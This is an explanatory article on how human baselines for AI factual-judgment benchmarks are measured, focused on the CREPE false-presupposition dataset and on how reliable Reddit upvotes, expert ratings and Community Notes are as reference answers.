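# Human baselines for factual judgment, with and without a consensus reference: what the upper bounds measure

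## What a human baseline for factual judgment is

A human baseline for factual judgment is the score people get, under stated conditions, on a test used to score AI language models. Factual judgment means deciding whether a claim, or an assumption behind a question, is true. The test, called a benchmark, is a fixed set of items with stored answers. Benchmark makers often measure a human baseline and may present it as a ceiling, or upper bound, on the score a model could reach.

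A human baseline depends heavily on the conditions under which people make their judgments. On one benchmark from 2022, people scored 85.1 when they read a trusted answer first and 70.9 when they had only the web to consult. Both figures are human baselines for the same task, and they differ because of how the benchmark's stored answers were produced.

### One question, from Reddit to a score

*CREPE* (Yu, Min and colleagues, 2022) is a benchmark built from about 8,400 questions on a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. About a quarter of the questions contain a false presupposition, which means the question rests on an assumption that is not true. For example, one user asked, "How exactly is current stored in power plants?" Power plants don't store current, which is a flow of charge that they generate as customers draw it. Grids that store energy do so in another form,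 such as water behind a dam or chemicals in a battery.

Another user replied, "It's not being stored at all", and described the grid as a balancing act between supply and demand. That reply got the most upvotes. For every question, Yu and colleagues used the top-voted comment as the reference, meaning a text given to annotators (the people who label the items) as a source of the right answer. A reference can also be an encyclopedia passage or an expert's explanation. A consensus reference is one chosen by votes, as here, or by expert agreement.

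The annotators read each question together with the comment and decided whether the comment pointed out a wrong assumption. They were told to assume that the comment was always correct, even if they had doubts about power plants, so the task was closer to reading comprehension than to physics. Two annotators labelled each question independently. If they disagreed, more annotators labelled it and the majority decided. The result is the gold label, which is the answer a benchmark counts as correct, whether or not it is true. The gold label for the power-plant question is "false presupposition", and the only other possible label is "none".

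Other benchmarks use different rules to combine several opinions into one label. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026), three annotators look for evidence on each claim. A verdict of "supported" or "refuted" takes precedence over "not enough information" because it comes with evidence, so one annotator who found a relevant web page can outweigh two who found nothing.

A model's answer earns credit if it matches the gold label, and human answers are scored the same way. People who are given the reference produce a with-reference score (the 85.1 above), while people who must find evidence on the web themselves produce a search-only score (the 70.9). Scoring doesn't require anyone to check whether power plants store current, and the label on this question is true because the commenter knew the subject.

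### Three quantities under one name

"How well people do" can mean three things. Agreement with the gold label is the share of items on which a person's answer matches the answer stored in the dataset, and benchmark scores normally measure this. Agreement between people is the share of items on which two people give the same answer, whatever the label. True accuracy is the share of judgments that match the facts.

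The table below has ten invented questions. F means "has a false presupposition" and N means "none". Ann and Bo read the reference, and Cy searches the web alone.

| Question | Facts | Gold label | Ann | Bo | Cy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | F | F | F | F | F |
| 2 | F | F | F | F | F |
| 3 | F | F | F | F | N |
| 4 | F | N | N | N | F |
| 5 | N | F | F | F | N |
| 6 | N | N | N | N | N |
| 7 | N | N | N | N | N |
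| 8 | N | N | N | N | N |
| 9 | N | N | N | N | N |
| 10 | N | N | F | N | N |
| Matches with gold label | | | 9 | 10 | 7 |
| Matches with facts | | 8 | 7 | 8 | 9 |

The reference is wrong on questions 4 and 5, so the gold labels for those questions are wrong too. The reference error is the share of items whose label, drawn from the reference, is false, which here is 20%. Bo follows the reference faithfully and gets a perfect score, but only eight of Bo's answers are true. Bo agrees with Ann on nine questions. Bo's wrong answers to questions 4 and 5 are marked correct because they match the gold labels. A mistake that the judge and the gold label both take from the same source is called a shared error. Cy makes one real mistake but loses three points, because Cy's correct answers to questions 4 and 5 are marked wrong. Cy therefore ranks last on the benchmark despite having the highest true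 accuracy.

The quantities in the invented table also differ in practice, though usually by less. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes SimpleQA, an OpenAI benchmark of short factual questions whose gold answers two people had already agreed on. A third person answered 1,000 of the questions and matched the gold answer on 94.4%. Wei and colleagues then checked the 56 misses by hand. The automatic grader had wrongly rejected 15 good answers. In 13 cases the person had made a mistake, by answering incompletely or contradicting their own source. The remaining 28 came from faults in the data, such as an ambiguous question or two reputable sources with different dates. Clear human mistakes therefore account for 1.3 points of the 5.6-point shortfall. Wei and colleagues estimate the benchmark's error rate at around 3%, but the true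 rate could well be higher because they examined only the misses. If the third person and the gold answer were wrong in the same way, the item counted as a match.

People can also agree on a judgment that is wrong. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, two further annotators relabelled 50 claims to check the original labels, and all three sets of labels agreed on 94% of them. But the new annotators worked from the same passages used for the original judgments, so their agreement is good evidence that people read a passage the same way, but not that the passage is correct. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a survey of agreement measures, likewise distinguishes reliability (annotators apply a scheme consistently) from validity (the scheme captures what it is meant to capture).

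True accuracy is the hardest of the three to measure, because someone has to know the answers independently of the people being tested. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) measured it in *DeepFact* for long research reports written by AI systems. They planted errors, such as a reversed cause or an overgeneralisation, in some sentences from the reports, and added a smaller number of narrow claims that they had confirmed against the cited source. They hid these among the ordinary claims that PhD-level specialists were checking in their own fields. Working without AI help, the specialists judged 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly, which is low for people whose verdicts would ordinarily become gold labels. Four in five of the hidden claims contained a planted error, a much higher share than in a normal report, so the figure mostly measures how often experts catch errors.

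### F1, macro-F1 and kappa

CREPE's scores are not percentages of questions answered correctly. They are macro-F1 scores, which need a little arithmetic.

Suppose 25 of 100 questions have a false presupposition, the same share as in CREPE's test set. A judge flags 30 questions, and 20 of the flags are right. Precision is the share of flags that are right, 20 out of 30, or 66.7%. Recall is the share of the false presuppositions that the judge found, 20 out of 25, or 80%. F1 combines precision P and recall R into one number, their harmonic mean:

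F1 = 2 × P × R / (P + R)

The harmonic mean here is 72.7%. A harmonic mean stays close to the smaller of its two inputs. Wei and colleagues, who use the same formula for a similar pair of quantities, note that inputs of 80% and 19% give about 30%, while a plain average would give almost 50%.

The same calculation works for the other class. The judge answered "none" 70 times and was right 65 times, out of 75 questions where "none" was correct, which makes an F1 of 89.7%. Macro-F1 is the average of F1 over the classes, with each class counted equally, so this judge scores 81.2. Equal counting is the point of the measure, as two lazy strategies show. (A class that the judge never gets right has an F1 of zero.)

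| Strategy | Questions right | F1, false presupposition | F1, none | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The judge above | 85% | 72.7 | 89.7 | 81.2 |
| Always answer "none" | 75% | 0 | 85.7 | 42.9 |
| Always answer "false presupposition" | 25% | 40.0 | 0 | 20.0 |

Yu and colleagues report the same 42.9 and 20.0 for these strategies on their test set, and 47.8 for random guessing. A score of 70.9 is therefore only about 23 points above guessing.

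Two judges can agree by luck or by giving most items the same label, so Cohen's kappa corrects their agreement for chance. The formula is κ = (P<sub>o</sub> − P<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − P<sub>e</sub>), where P<sub>o</sub> is the share of items on which the judges agree and P<sub>e</sub> is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is no better than chance, and a negative value is worse than chance.

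Ann and Bo agree on 90% of the questions in the first table. Chance alone would give them 50%, so their kappa is 0.8.

Correcting for chance agreement can reverse a conclusion drawn from raw accuracy. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (Dooskin, 2026), a report from the company Squoosh, tested whether a language model can predict which of two versions of a web page will do better with real visitors. On the 33 held-out trials where the model's repeated votes were unanimous, it was right 75.8% of the time. But the newer version had won 93.9% of those trials, so always picking the newer version would have been more accurate, and the model's kappa against the results was −0.10.

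Dooskin also had 15 human experts make predictions. They agreed with one another at a kappa of 0.53, and with the actual results at about zero. The experts seem to have shared beliefs about what works on a web page, and Dooskin estimates that all 15 together carried about as much independent information as two people. Predicting what visitors will do is not factual judgment, and Squoosh has a stake in the comparison because it sells an automated alternative to those experts. The finding is still useful because a live trial provides an outside truth to check the predictions against, which few factual benchmarks have.

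### Why researchers report human scores

The most modest reason to collect a human baseline is to show that people can do the task at all. A few people are enough for this, provided someone checks why they fail. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) is a Google DeepMind benchmark of elementary tasks, such as counting the mugs in a picture. Four people attempted each of its 315 starting questions without tools, and a reviewer sorted their misses into human slips and faults in the question or its stored answer. Kelly and colleagues dropped every question that fewer than three of the four people solved, and an audit removed more. Individual accuracy was 80.3% on the full set and 90.8% on the 136 questions that survived, where all 50 remaining misses were human errors. These results show that people can do the tasks, but 90.8% is not the level of human ability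 on such tasks, because the questions people found hardest were removed.

A second reason is to show that models have room to improve. This requires an estimate of the best score anyone could get, so the baseline should come from the people best placed to judge, with time and good sources. Yu and colleagues use their with-reference score as such an upper bound, though it may not actually limit a model. A gap between a model's score and the bound shows room to improve only if a better model would get the missed items right, and some misses may instead reflect errors in the labels. *TruthfulQA* (2021), a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions, estimates that people would disagree with 2–6% of its evaluations, and warns that very small differences between models might reflect only that disagreement.

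Even a careful expert baseline depends on which mistakes are counted. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), experts with PhD-level knowledge scored 65% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions from 2023, or 74% after discounting mistakes they recognised themselves. The best model of the time scored 39%, so the room for improvement was 26 or 35 points, depending on whether those mistakes count as part of human performance. Within roughly a year, models had passed the expert range, and the baseline that had been a distant target became evidence that machines had overtaken people.

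That claim requires the most rigorous baseline. In *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023) re-examined the human scores on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests on which models had appeared to beat people. On most of the tests, people had answered only a small sample of the questions the models answered, in one case 3% of them. Some human scores were averages of individuals, while others came from a majority vote of five workers and so were not any one person's score. One test paid its workers $3.60 an hour. These differences make it hard to say what the models had beaten.

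*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a fair comparison would give people and AI systems the same tasks, instructions, answer format and tools. The human sample would be large, demographically representative and limited to adults with at least a secondary education. Results would show where a system falls in the distribution of human scores instead of comparing it with a single number.

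Whether a model beats the human baseline can depend on which people are tested. In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave models and 1,667 adults closely matched versions of a task that involved telling real portraits from AI-generated ones. People in their twenties averaged 88.5% and people in their sixties 65.9%. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 87.1%, statistically level with the younger group and 21 points ahead of the older one. A newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 92.8%, above every age group's average.

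Readers can judge such comparisons only if the report describes the human participants. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of models' chemical and biological abilities, calls for reporting the number of participants, their qualifications, how the researchers recruited them, the conditions they worked under, and any important differences from the model's test. CREPE's human scores come from two workers, who answered 186 questions under each condition. Two workers are enough to show that people can do the task, but far too few to show where a model would rank among humans in general.

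## The CREPE experiment: people with and without the top-voted comment

Yu and colleagues, at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, posted the CREPE preprint in November 2022 and published a revised version at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) in July 2023. Most question-answering datasets of the time were built as if every question had a proper answer. CREPE was meant to test whether a system can detect that a question is based on a mistake. The paper is mainly about the dataset and the models of 2022, and it covers the two human scores in a few paragraphs and two rows of a results table.

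### From forum post to gold label

CREPE's questions come from the Reddit forum Explain Like I'm Five (ELI5). *ELI5* (Fan, Jernite and colleagues, 2019) had already turned the forum into a dataset of 272,000 questions. The dataset includes only questions with at least two more upvotes than downvotes and at least one answer that met the same threshold, and it uses the highest-scoring answer as the reference. For 63% of the questions, at least one other answer also met the threshold, so the reference was often one of several answers that readers liked.

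Yu and colleagues followed this procedure with a higher vote threshold and divided the questions by date into a training set, a development set for comparing versions of a model, and a test set for the main scores.

| Set | Posted | Labelled questions | With a false presupposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 2018 | 3,462 | 907 (26.2%) |
| Development | January–June 2019 | 2,000 | 544 (27.2%) |
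| Test | July–December 2019 | 3,004 | 751 (25.0%) |
| Total | | 8,466 | 2,202 (26.0%) |

Forum users often repeat each other's questions, which could let a model score well by recalling an old one. Earlier researchers reported that 81% of the validation questions in the original ELI5 dataset paraphrased a training question. Yu and colleagues rechecked 104 questions with a stricter definition of a paraphrase and found that 23% did. A program that copied the label of the most similar training question scored only 54.1 on CREPE's test set, compared with 47.8 for random guessing.

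Using the top comment meant that annotators didn't have to decide what the asker had assumed, which is difficult because people disagree about what a question takes for granted. They also didn't have to check facts on every subject that came up, which takes long web searches that can still miss the evidence. Yu and colleagues reasoned that if readers had voted a correction to the top, the asker had probably made that mistake and the correction was probably right.

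Thirty workers passed a 20-question qualifying test and labelled the dataset for about $13 an hour. Two workers annotated each question. Each first checked whether the question was subjective or the comment uninformative, and the question was dropped if either worker found one of these problems. After labelling the question, each worker wrote down any wrong assumption and its correction as separate short statements.

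The two annotators often disagreed, even though both could see the comment. In the ACL version, Yu and colleagues report that first-round labels matched on 75% of questions, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.43. If both figures describe the same judgments, annotators flagged about a third of the questions at first. In the finished dataset, 26% are flagged, so roughly three in four disputed questions must have ended up labelled "none".

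One disputed question was how executives can sit on the boards of several large companies at once. The top comment explained that boards meet only occasionally and leave daily business to the chief executive. This corrects the asker only if they thought boards ran companies day to day, and it's unclear from the question whether they did.

The paper gives two accounts of how such disputes were resolved. In the main text, a third annotator labels the question and the majority of the three decides. In Appendix B, the two finished annotations go to two validators, who come from a smaller group of strong workers who are active Reddit users and earn $18 an hour. The validators judge whether each annotation is valid, and a third validator joins if they disagree. These procedures could produce different labels because a validator, unlike a third annotator who starts afresh, sees what the first two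 wrote and may be persuaded by a well-written correction. Both versions of the paper contain both accounts, and the difference affects about a quarter of the labels.

Yu and colleagues sorted 50 of the flagged questions by hand according to the type of mistake. In 30% the main verb was wrong, as in the question about power plants storing current. In 22% the asker gave something a property it lacks. For example, someone asked how martial artists break cement blocks without breaking a hand, and the commenter replied that the blocks are weak. Another 22% assumed a false connection between facts. One asker wondered why modern technology can't reproduce Roman concrete, but the commenter said the obstacle is that the recipe was lost. About two-thirds of the comments contained an obvious cue that they were correcting the question, usually a negation and usually in the first sentence. In the rest,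 the reader had to infer the correction.

The 25% figure depends on what counts as a correction. *How Do We Answer Complex Questions* (2022), a study of the structure of long-form answers, found that only about 10% of answers from the same forum rejected an assumption in the question. Yu and colleagues attribute the difference to partial rejections, which they counted and the other study did not. In CREPE, a comment such as "some insects don't have that short a lifespan, but mostly..." is enough for the question's assumption to count as false. A person without the comment has to guess whether such an exception matters.

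### Two tracks for models, two conditions for people

CREPE has two tracks. In the main track, a model receives only the question and may search for evidence anywhere except Reddit and Quora, where people ask similar questions. In the "gold-comment" track, it also receives the comment that the annotators used, so it doesn't need to search. On both tracks, the model decides whether the question has a false presupposition. The human scores of 85.1 and 70.9 are for this task only, and not for a second task in which the model writes out the presupposition and a correction.

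Yu and colleagues recruited two workers, who judged 186 questions for each of the two tracks. For one track, the workers read the top comment and treated it as true, both about the facts and about what the asker had assumed. For the other, they searched the web, again without Reddit or Quora, and made the best judgment they could.

The models were classifiers built on RoBERTa, a 2019 language model commonly trained to classify text. The best classifier on the gold-comment track took the question and the comment together as input. The main-track classifier received the question and five passages that a search component picked from a 2019 copy of Wikipedia, and it scored 66.3. Yu and colleagues then used the gold-comment classifier to label about 196,000 more questions and added them to the training data, which raised the main-track score to 67.1. A third classifier received only the question.

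| Who judged | Evidence | Macro-F1, test set |
|---|---|---|
| People | Top-voted comment | 85.1 |
| People | Web search without Reddit or Quora | 70.9 |
| Best 2022 model with the comment | Top-voted comment | 75.6 |
| Best 2022 model without the comment | Wikipedia passages | 67.1 |
| Question-only classifier | None | 66.9 |

The model scores are now out of date. RoBERTa was already three years old, and Yu and colleagues tried the large language models of the day on only a few examples. They sampled six answers from InstructGPT, an OpenAI model, to a question about Newton's third law, and none identified the asker's mistake. In the ACL version they added a question about the calories in flavoured seltzer. The March 2023 release of ChatGPT missed the question's false assumption, and the May release identified it.

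### Eighteen points or four

The best model without the comment scored 18 points below people who had the comment and 4 points below people who searched, so models seemed either far behind people or close to them, depending on which group they were compared with.

The 18-point gap is between a model that had to find its own evidence and people who read the comment behind the gold labels, so it reflects the advantage of having the comment as well as any difference in judgment. When both had the comment, the gap was 9.5 points, which Yu and colleagues cite as room for improvement even on the easier track. When neither had it, the gap was 3.8 points. That comparison is fairer than the 18-point one, but people could search most of the web, while the model was limited to five Wikipedia passages.

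The model had its own advantage because it was trained on CREPE's labels. The question-only classifier shows how much this training helped. Without looking anything up, it scored 66.9, almost the same as the model with Wikipedia and 4 points below people with a search engine. It could only have learned which patterns of wording tend to go with each label. Yu and colleagues take the two models' similar scores as a sign that the search component was failing to find useful passages.

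Training on CREPE even mattered more than seeing the comment. Yu and colleagues took classifiers trained on two older datasets, one about whether a sentence follows from another and one of yes/no questions, and tested them on CREPE's questions and comments without further training. They scored 54.2 and 58.2, well below the classifier that was trained on CREPE but saw no comment. A score near 67 in 2022 was therefore weak evidence that a model could tell true assumptions from false ones.

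### Why 85.1 became an upper bound

In the preprint, Yu and colleagues explain twice why they regard the with-reference score as an upper bound. When describing the human conditions, they say that the comment comes "from multiple online users or domain experts". They expected people who searched to do worse because a single worker would be making the decision. When discussing the results, they call the comment "an aggregation of many active users of the community" and conclude that it is reasonable to treat it as ground truth, and the human score with the comment as an upper bound.

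The top-voted comment is an aggregate only in a loose sense, because one user writes it and the others vote on it. Their votes affect which comment ranks first, but they don't add any knowledge to its text.

The ACL version has the same human scores but makes a weaker claim for the comment.

| Subject | Preprint, November 2022 | ACL version, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Score with the comment | An upper bound, because many users or experts are behind the comment | An upper bound, with no reason attached |
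| Score from searching | Probably below the bound, because one worker decides | The same |
| Standing of the comment | Reasonable to treat as ground truth | Reasonable to use for deciding the label |
| Stated limitation | No separate section | Top comments only partly solve the problem that presuppositions are debatable |

The ACL version keeps "ground truth" in only one place, where Yu and colleagues describe what the two workers were to assume. This instructs the workers but makes no claim about the comments themselves. Yu and colleagues replaced the sentence that did make such a claim with a more practical defence of the comment as a sensible way to settle a label, and they suggest that future researchers find ways to allow for ambiguous cases. This position is easier to defend, but it gives less support to the term "upper bound", which they kept, because a convenient rule for choosing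 labels doesn't by itself show that no model could do better than people who follow it.

### How precise the human scores are

A score from 186 questions would change somewhat with a different 186. For a simple proportion, such as the share of questions answered correctly, the usual 95% interval is

p ± 1.96 × √( p(1 − p) / n )

where p is the observed proportion and n is the number of questions. With p = 0.851 and n = 186, the margin is 5.1 points. With p = 0.709 it is 6.5 points.

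*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) warns that this formula understates uncertainty in small samples. In its simulations with 100 questions, intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time did so 92.5% of the time. It recommends a Bayesian alternative or the Wilson interval, which moves the estimate slightly towards 50% and is more reliable in small samples. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) also recommends Wilson for right-or-wrong scores. With 186 questions, the choice of interval makes little difference.

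A larger problem is that CREPE's scores are macro-F1, which is not a proportion. Half of a macro-F1 score comes from the false-presupposition class, which would contain only about 46 of the 186 questions. The last column of the table below accounts for this, assuming that a quarter of the questions had a false presupposition and that people flagged about that many.

| Human score | Simple formula | Wilson interval | Rough interval for macro-F1 |
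|---|---|---|---|
| 85.1, with the comment | 80–90 | 79–90 | 79–91 |
| 70.9, searching | 64–77 | 64–77 | 63–78 |

The two human intervals don't overlap under any of the three methods, which supports the main result that the comment changed how often these workers matched the gold labels. The difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 5 to 24 points. The 9.5-point gap between people and the best model with the comment also looks real.

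The 3.8-point gap between people who searched and the best model without the comment can't be distinguished from zero. That model's score of 67.1 and the question-only classifier's 66.9 both lie inside the interval for people who searched. Even if the gap had stayed at 3.8 points, Yu and colleagues would have needed human answers to about 700 questions to show that it wasn't zero.

The margins may be even wider. Yu and colleagues also report human scores for the development set (86.4 with the comment and 70.9 without), but give only one question count per track, 186. If those questions were split evenly between the development and test sets, each test score is based on 93 questions, and the simple margins grow to about 7 and 9 points.

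### What two workers can represent

These intervals account for the choice of questions but not the choice of people, whose effect can hardly be estimated from two workers. Yu and colleagues don't give the workers' separate scores, so we can't tell whether both scored near 71 when searching or one scored 62 and the other 80. By contrast, for one test in SuperGLUE, the set of language tests that Tedeschi and colleagues re-examined in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, four people each judged 100 items and scored between 79% and 82%. Four people is still a small sample, but the narrow range suggests that the average didn't depend on one unusually good or bad judge.

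Two workers are enough to show that having the comment helps. From the description, the same two people seem to have worked under both conditions. If so, the finding is stronger than the sample size suggests, because the difference can't come from one pair being more capable than the other. Differences in the questions could still explain part of it, since Yu and colleagues don't say whether both conditions used the same 186 questions.

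Two workers can't show how well people in general would do, or how much experts would gain. Yu and colleagues don't report the workers' education, how long they spent searching, or whether they had helped label the dataset. Someone who had helped would know, for example, that a minor exception can count as a false presupposition, and could score higher for that reason without knowing more about the world.

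This was an ordinary human evaluation by the standards of the field. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 284 papers in which people judged long texts written by models. Among the papers that gave the numbers, the median was three annotators and 170 samples, and a fifth used two annotators. None had calculated its required sample size in advance. Judging a model's writing is a different task from setting a baseline, but baselines have similar gaps. *HumanVQA* (2026) examined reports on 101 benchmarks for models that interpret images and found that 49 had a human baseline, of which only one stated a time limit for participants.

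## How reliable crowd-voted and expert answers are as references

CREPE's method assumes that top-voted comments are probably right. Among the 50 flagged questions they sorted by type, Yu and colleagues found only one labelling mistake, on a question about why we can't make plastic decompose faster. But that count reflects how well annotators read the comments, not whether the comments were true.

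### What upvotes select for

Reddit users can upvote an answer they approve of for any reason. Many readers of ELI5 are there because they don't know the answer, so they can judge whether an explanation is clear more easily than whether it is true. *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2023) compared the reasons experts and paid non-experts gave for preferring one answer to another. Ease of understanding was the most common deciding reason in both groups. Experts mentioned factual accuracy in 36 of 50 explanations and non-experts in 20, and the non-experts put more weight on conciseness and specific detail.

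Votes also favour comments that arrive early. *Content Quality vs. Attention Allocation* (2024) found that early comments on Reddit's mental-health forums tend to collect more votes whatever their quality, and that comments from the first half-hour were worse than those from the next half-hour on all eight measures. Older comments have had more readers, which explains part of their advantage. But the advantage was larger than in a simulation where voters picked at random among the comments available. Ranking probably explains the rest, because people look at the top of a list first. *Consumers and Curators* (2017) found that Reddit users were about four times as likely to interact with the top post as with the tenth.

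Vote counts only roughly track what people like, so they can't be assumed to track which answers are correct. In *GuessTheKarma* (2018), players of an online game compared pairs of images from Reddit. The majority preferred the image with the higher Reddit score in 68% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

### When many votes add up to accuracy

The best argument for trusting a crowd is a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and each of n voters (an odd number) is right with probability p. If the voters judge independently, the probability that the majority is right is

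P = Σ C(n, k) × p<sup>k</sup> × (1 − p)<sup>n−k</sup>, summed over every k greater than n/2

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k voters out of n. If p is above one half, P rises towards certainty as the crowd grows. With 101 voters who are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right 98% of the time. If p is below one half, as it may be for a popular misconception, a larger crowd makes things worse: at 40% each, the same 101 voters produce a correct majority only 2% of the time.

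The voters' independence matters just as much. Suppose some of the 101 voters copy whoever votes first, while the others judge for themselves and are right 60% of the time.

| Voters who copy the first vote | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|
| 0 | 98% |
| 10 | 91% |
| 20 | 71% |
| 30 | 61% |

If 30 people in a crowd of 101 copy the first vote, the crowd is barely more reliable than one person, because a wrong first vote becomes 31 wrong votes and 51 of the other 70 people would have to be right to overturn it.

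There is experimental evidence that seeing a comment's score or rank sways how people vote on it. In *Social Influence Bias*, Muchnik and two colleagues randomly altered the ratings of comments on a news site and measured how later readers rated them. MIT News describes the site as similar to Reddit and gives the number of comments as 101,281. Raising a comment's rating made further positive ratings 32% more likely and increased its final rating by 25% on average. Readers tended to correct ratings that had been lowered, so the artificial increases lasted longer than the decreases.

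The effect may be weaker on Reddit itself. In *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* (2016), a random upvote raised the scores of Reddit comments only slightly, and the increase wasn't statistically significant once the top 1% of scores were excluded. But hiding the scores wouldn't make voters independent if they had all picked up the same wrong idea elsewhere, as Dooskin's web-design experts apparently had.

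ELI5 also departs from the theorem because its readers can choose only among the comments that were posted, so the top one may just be the best of a poor set.

### Top-voted Reddit answers compared with other answers

In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained OpenAI's GPT-3 to search the web and answer questions from Reddit's ELI5 forum with references. To compare its answers with the top-voted Reddit answers, they removed the references and hired new raters, who received only brief instructions to judge accuracy, coherence and usefulness and to look up claims that weren't obvious. The raters preferred WebGPT's answer 69% of the time, with ties counted as half. The figure for an earlier system was 23%.

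Nakano and colleagues put more trust in a different comparison, in which WebGPT's answers won 56% of the time against answers written by people using the same browser. They trust the comparison with top-voted ELI5 answers less because accuracy is hard to judge without references, the two kinds of answer differed in style, and many ELI5 questions attract only a few low-effort replies. *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering* (2021) also reports that its raters, mostly computer-science graduate students, often didn't know the subject well enough to say which answer was correct. The 69% is therefore good evidence that the top-voted answer was often not the best one available, but weak evidence that it was false.

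Xu and colleagues tried to fix this by hiring people with degrees in seven fields. In 65 pairs, both answers came from Reddit users, and the experts chose the one with more upvotes 62.4% of the time on average. With so few pairs, the margin of error is about 12 points either way, so upvotes may have predicted the experts' choices little better than chance. In another 75 pairs, the experts compared a highly upvoted answer with one from GPT-3 and preferred GPT-3's 61.8% of the time. They preferred it in 90% of comparisons in economics and in law, but only 24% in history. The history result may be partly because some questions came from AskHistorians, a forum whose moderators delete answers that lack depth.

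Sachdeva, Song and colleagues (2024) ran a larger comparison in *Localizing and Mitigating Errors in Long-form Question Answering*, asking experts to choose between GPT-4's answer and the top-voted Reddit answer to 698 newer ELI5 questions. The experts preferred GPT-4's answer 80.7% of the time, and chose Reddit's in no more than a third of comparisons in any field. But when they marked the errors in each answer, both kinds scored high on factual accuracy. The common faults were missing information and unhelpful examples or links. The experts often disagreed about which answer was better. Their agreement, corrected for chance, averaged 0.36 and was only 0.01 in physics.

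One error they marked shows why a false statement in a comment needn't produce a false label. Asked why some countries can't build nuclear weapons, the top commenter wrote that uranium is a fairly rare element and that a bomb needs a large amount of a very rare isotope. The expert objected that uranium isn't rare, but the point about the isotope still stands and answers the question.

An accurate comment can also lead to a false label, because the commenter may answer helpfully without mentioning that the question rests on a mistake. Annotators who follow the comment would then choose "none". Sachdeva and colleagues' experts found misconceptions in about 40% of the technology and economics questions, while CREPE's annotators flagged about 26% of questions across all subjects. The two studies used different questions and definitions, so the gap is not an error rate, but it suggests that comments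 that leave out a misconception may cause more false labels than comments that say something false.

Doctors have checked Reddit's accuracy more directly, though only for entire discussions. *Health Advice from Internet Discussion Forums* (Cole, Watkins and Kleine, 2016) is a small audit in which 17 doctors and laypeople rated 25 health threads from three websites, with accuracy scored from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). Two doctors rated each of six Reddit threads about diabetes and HIV. Ten of their 12 accuracy ratings were 1 or 2, and the other two were 3. A Reddit thread titled "Is this chickenpox?" did much worse, with ratings of 5, 3, 4 and 5 from four doctors. The person asking wanted a diagnosis from a description, and no reader can know the answer in that case.

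### Community Notes and agreement across political lines

Community Notes, a voting system on X (formerly Twitter), is designed to deal with one kind of dependence between voters. Volunteers write short, sourced notes that add context to posts that may mislead, and other volunteers rate the notes as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. A note appears publicly only if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful.

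To decide this, an algorithm fits a simple equation to past ratings:

predicted rating = μ + i<sub>rater</sub> + i<sub>note</sub> + f<sub>rater</sub> × f<sub>note</sub>

Here μ is the overall average and i<sub>rater</sub> is how generous a rater tends to be. The algorithm places each rater on a scale, f<sub>rater</sub>, based on which notes they have liked, and in practice this scale runs from political left to right. The matching term, f<sub>note</sub>, measures how much a note appeals to one side. The remaining term, i<sub>note</sub>, is the support that neither generosity nor politics explains, and the note is shown if i<sub>note</sub> exceeds a threshold. A note that everyone on the left likes and everyone on the right rejects can therefore score lower than one that 60% of each side likes, even if most raters are on the left. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) explains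 that the calculation also pulls i<sub>note</sub> towards zero when a note has few ratings.

This corrects for political allegiance but not for a misconception that both sides share, and raters still judge whether a note is helpful. Even so, the notes did well in the best-known accuracy check. CIDRAP's *X's crowdsourced tool to counter COVID untruths mainly accurate, credible, researchers say* describes how a team led by the University of California at San Diego examined a random sample of 205 notes on COVID-19 vaccines, with an infectious-disease doctor and a virologist among the reviewers. The reviewers found 97% of the notes entirely accurate, 2% partly accurate and 0.5% (one note) inaccurate, according to ASCP's *Community Notes On X Debunk COVID-19 Vaccine Misinformation, Study Finds* (2024). Given the sample size, the true share with some inaccuracy could be anywhere from about 1% to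 6%. Vaccines are a favourable subject because health agencies and journals have already published answers to most of the claims.

Notes look less reliable when someone checks them against their own sources. In *Beyond the Crowd*, Wu, Fu and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4.1 to judge whether 634 health notes that the crowd had rated helpful cited relevant sources and represented them faithfully. About 11% failed on relevance, and another 14% (89 notes) cited relevant sources but misrepresented them. Two human experts reviewed those 89 and attributed the faults to missing support, misreading and overgeneralisation.

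These results don't contradict the vaccine study, because a note can be true and badly sourced. One post claimed that the American Heart Association had warned of irreversible heart damage in 90% of vaccinated people. The human note cited one of the association's pages about heart disease, which didn't mention vaccines. The page is useless as evidence against the post's claim, but the claim is still false. The 25% failure rate is better read as the share of helpful notes whose sources a careful reader couldn't rely on.

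Much of a note's accuracy may come from the people who choose which posts to write about, before anyone votes. *Fact-check?* (2026) examined 19,042 posts that X users had asked the chatbot Grok to verify. Volunteers had written notes flagging 25.4% of the posts Grok judged false and 10.0% of those it judged true. Raters then approved a note for display on 27.5% of the noted false posts and 15.5% of the noted true ones. Writers were therefore about 2.5 times as likely to flag a false post as a true one, and raters were about 1.8 times as likely to approve a note on a false post once it had been flagged. These ratios are approximate because Grok's verdicts contain errors.

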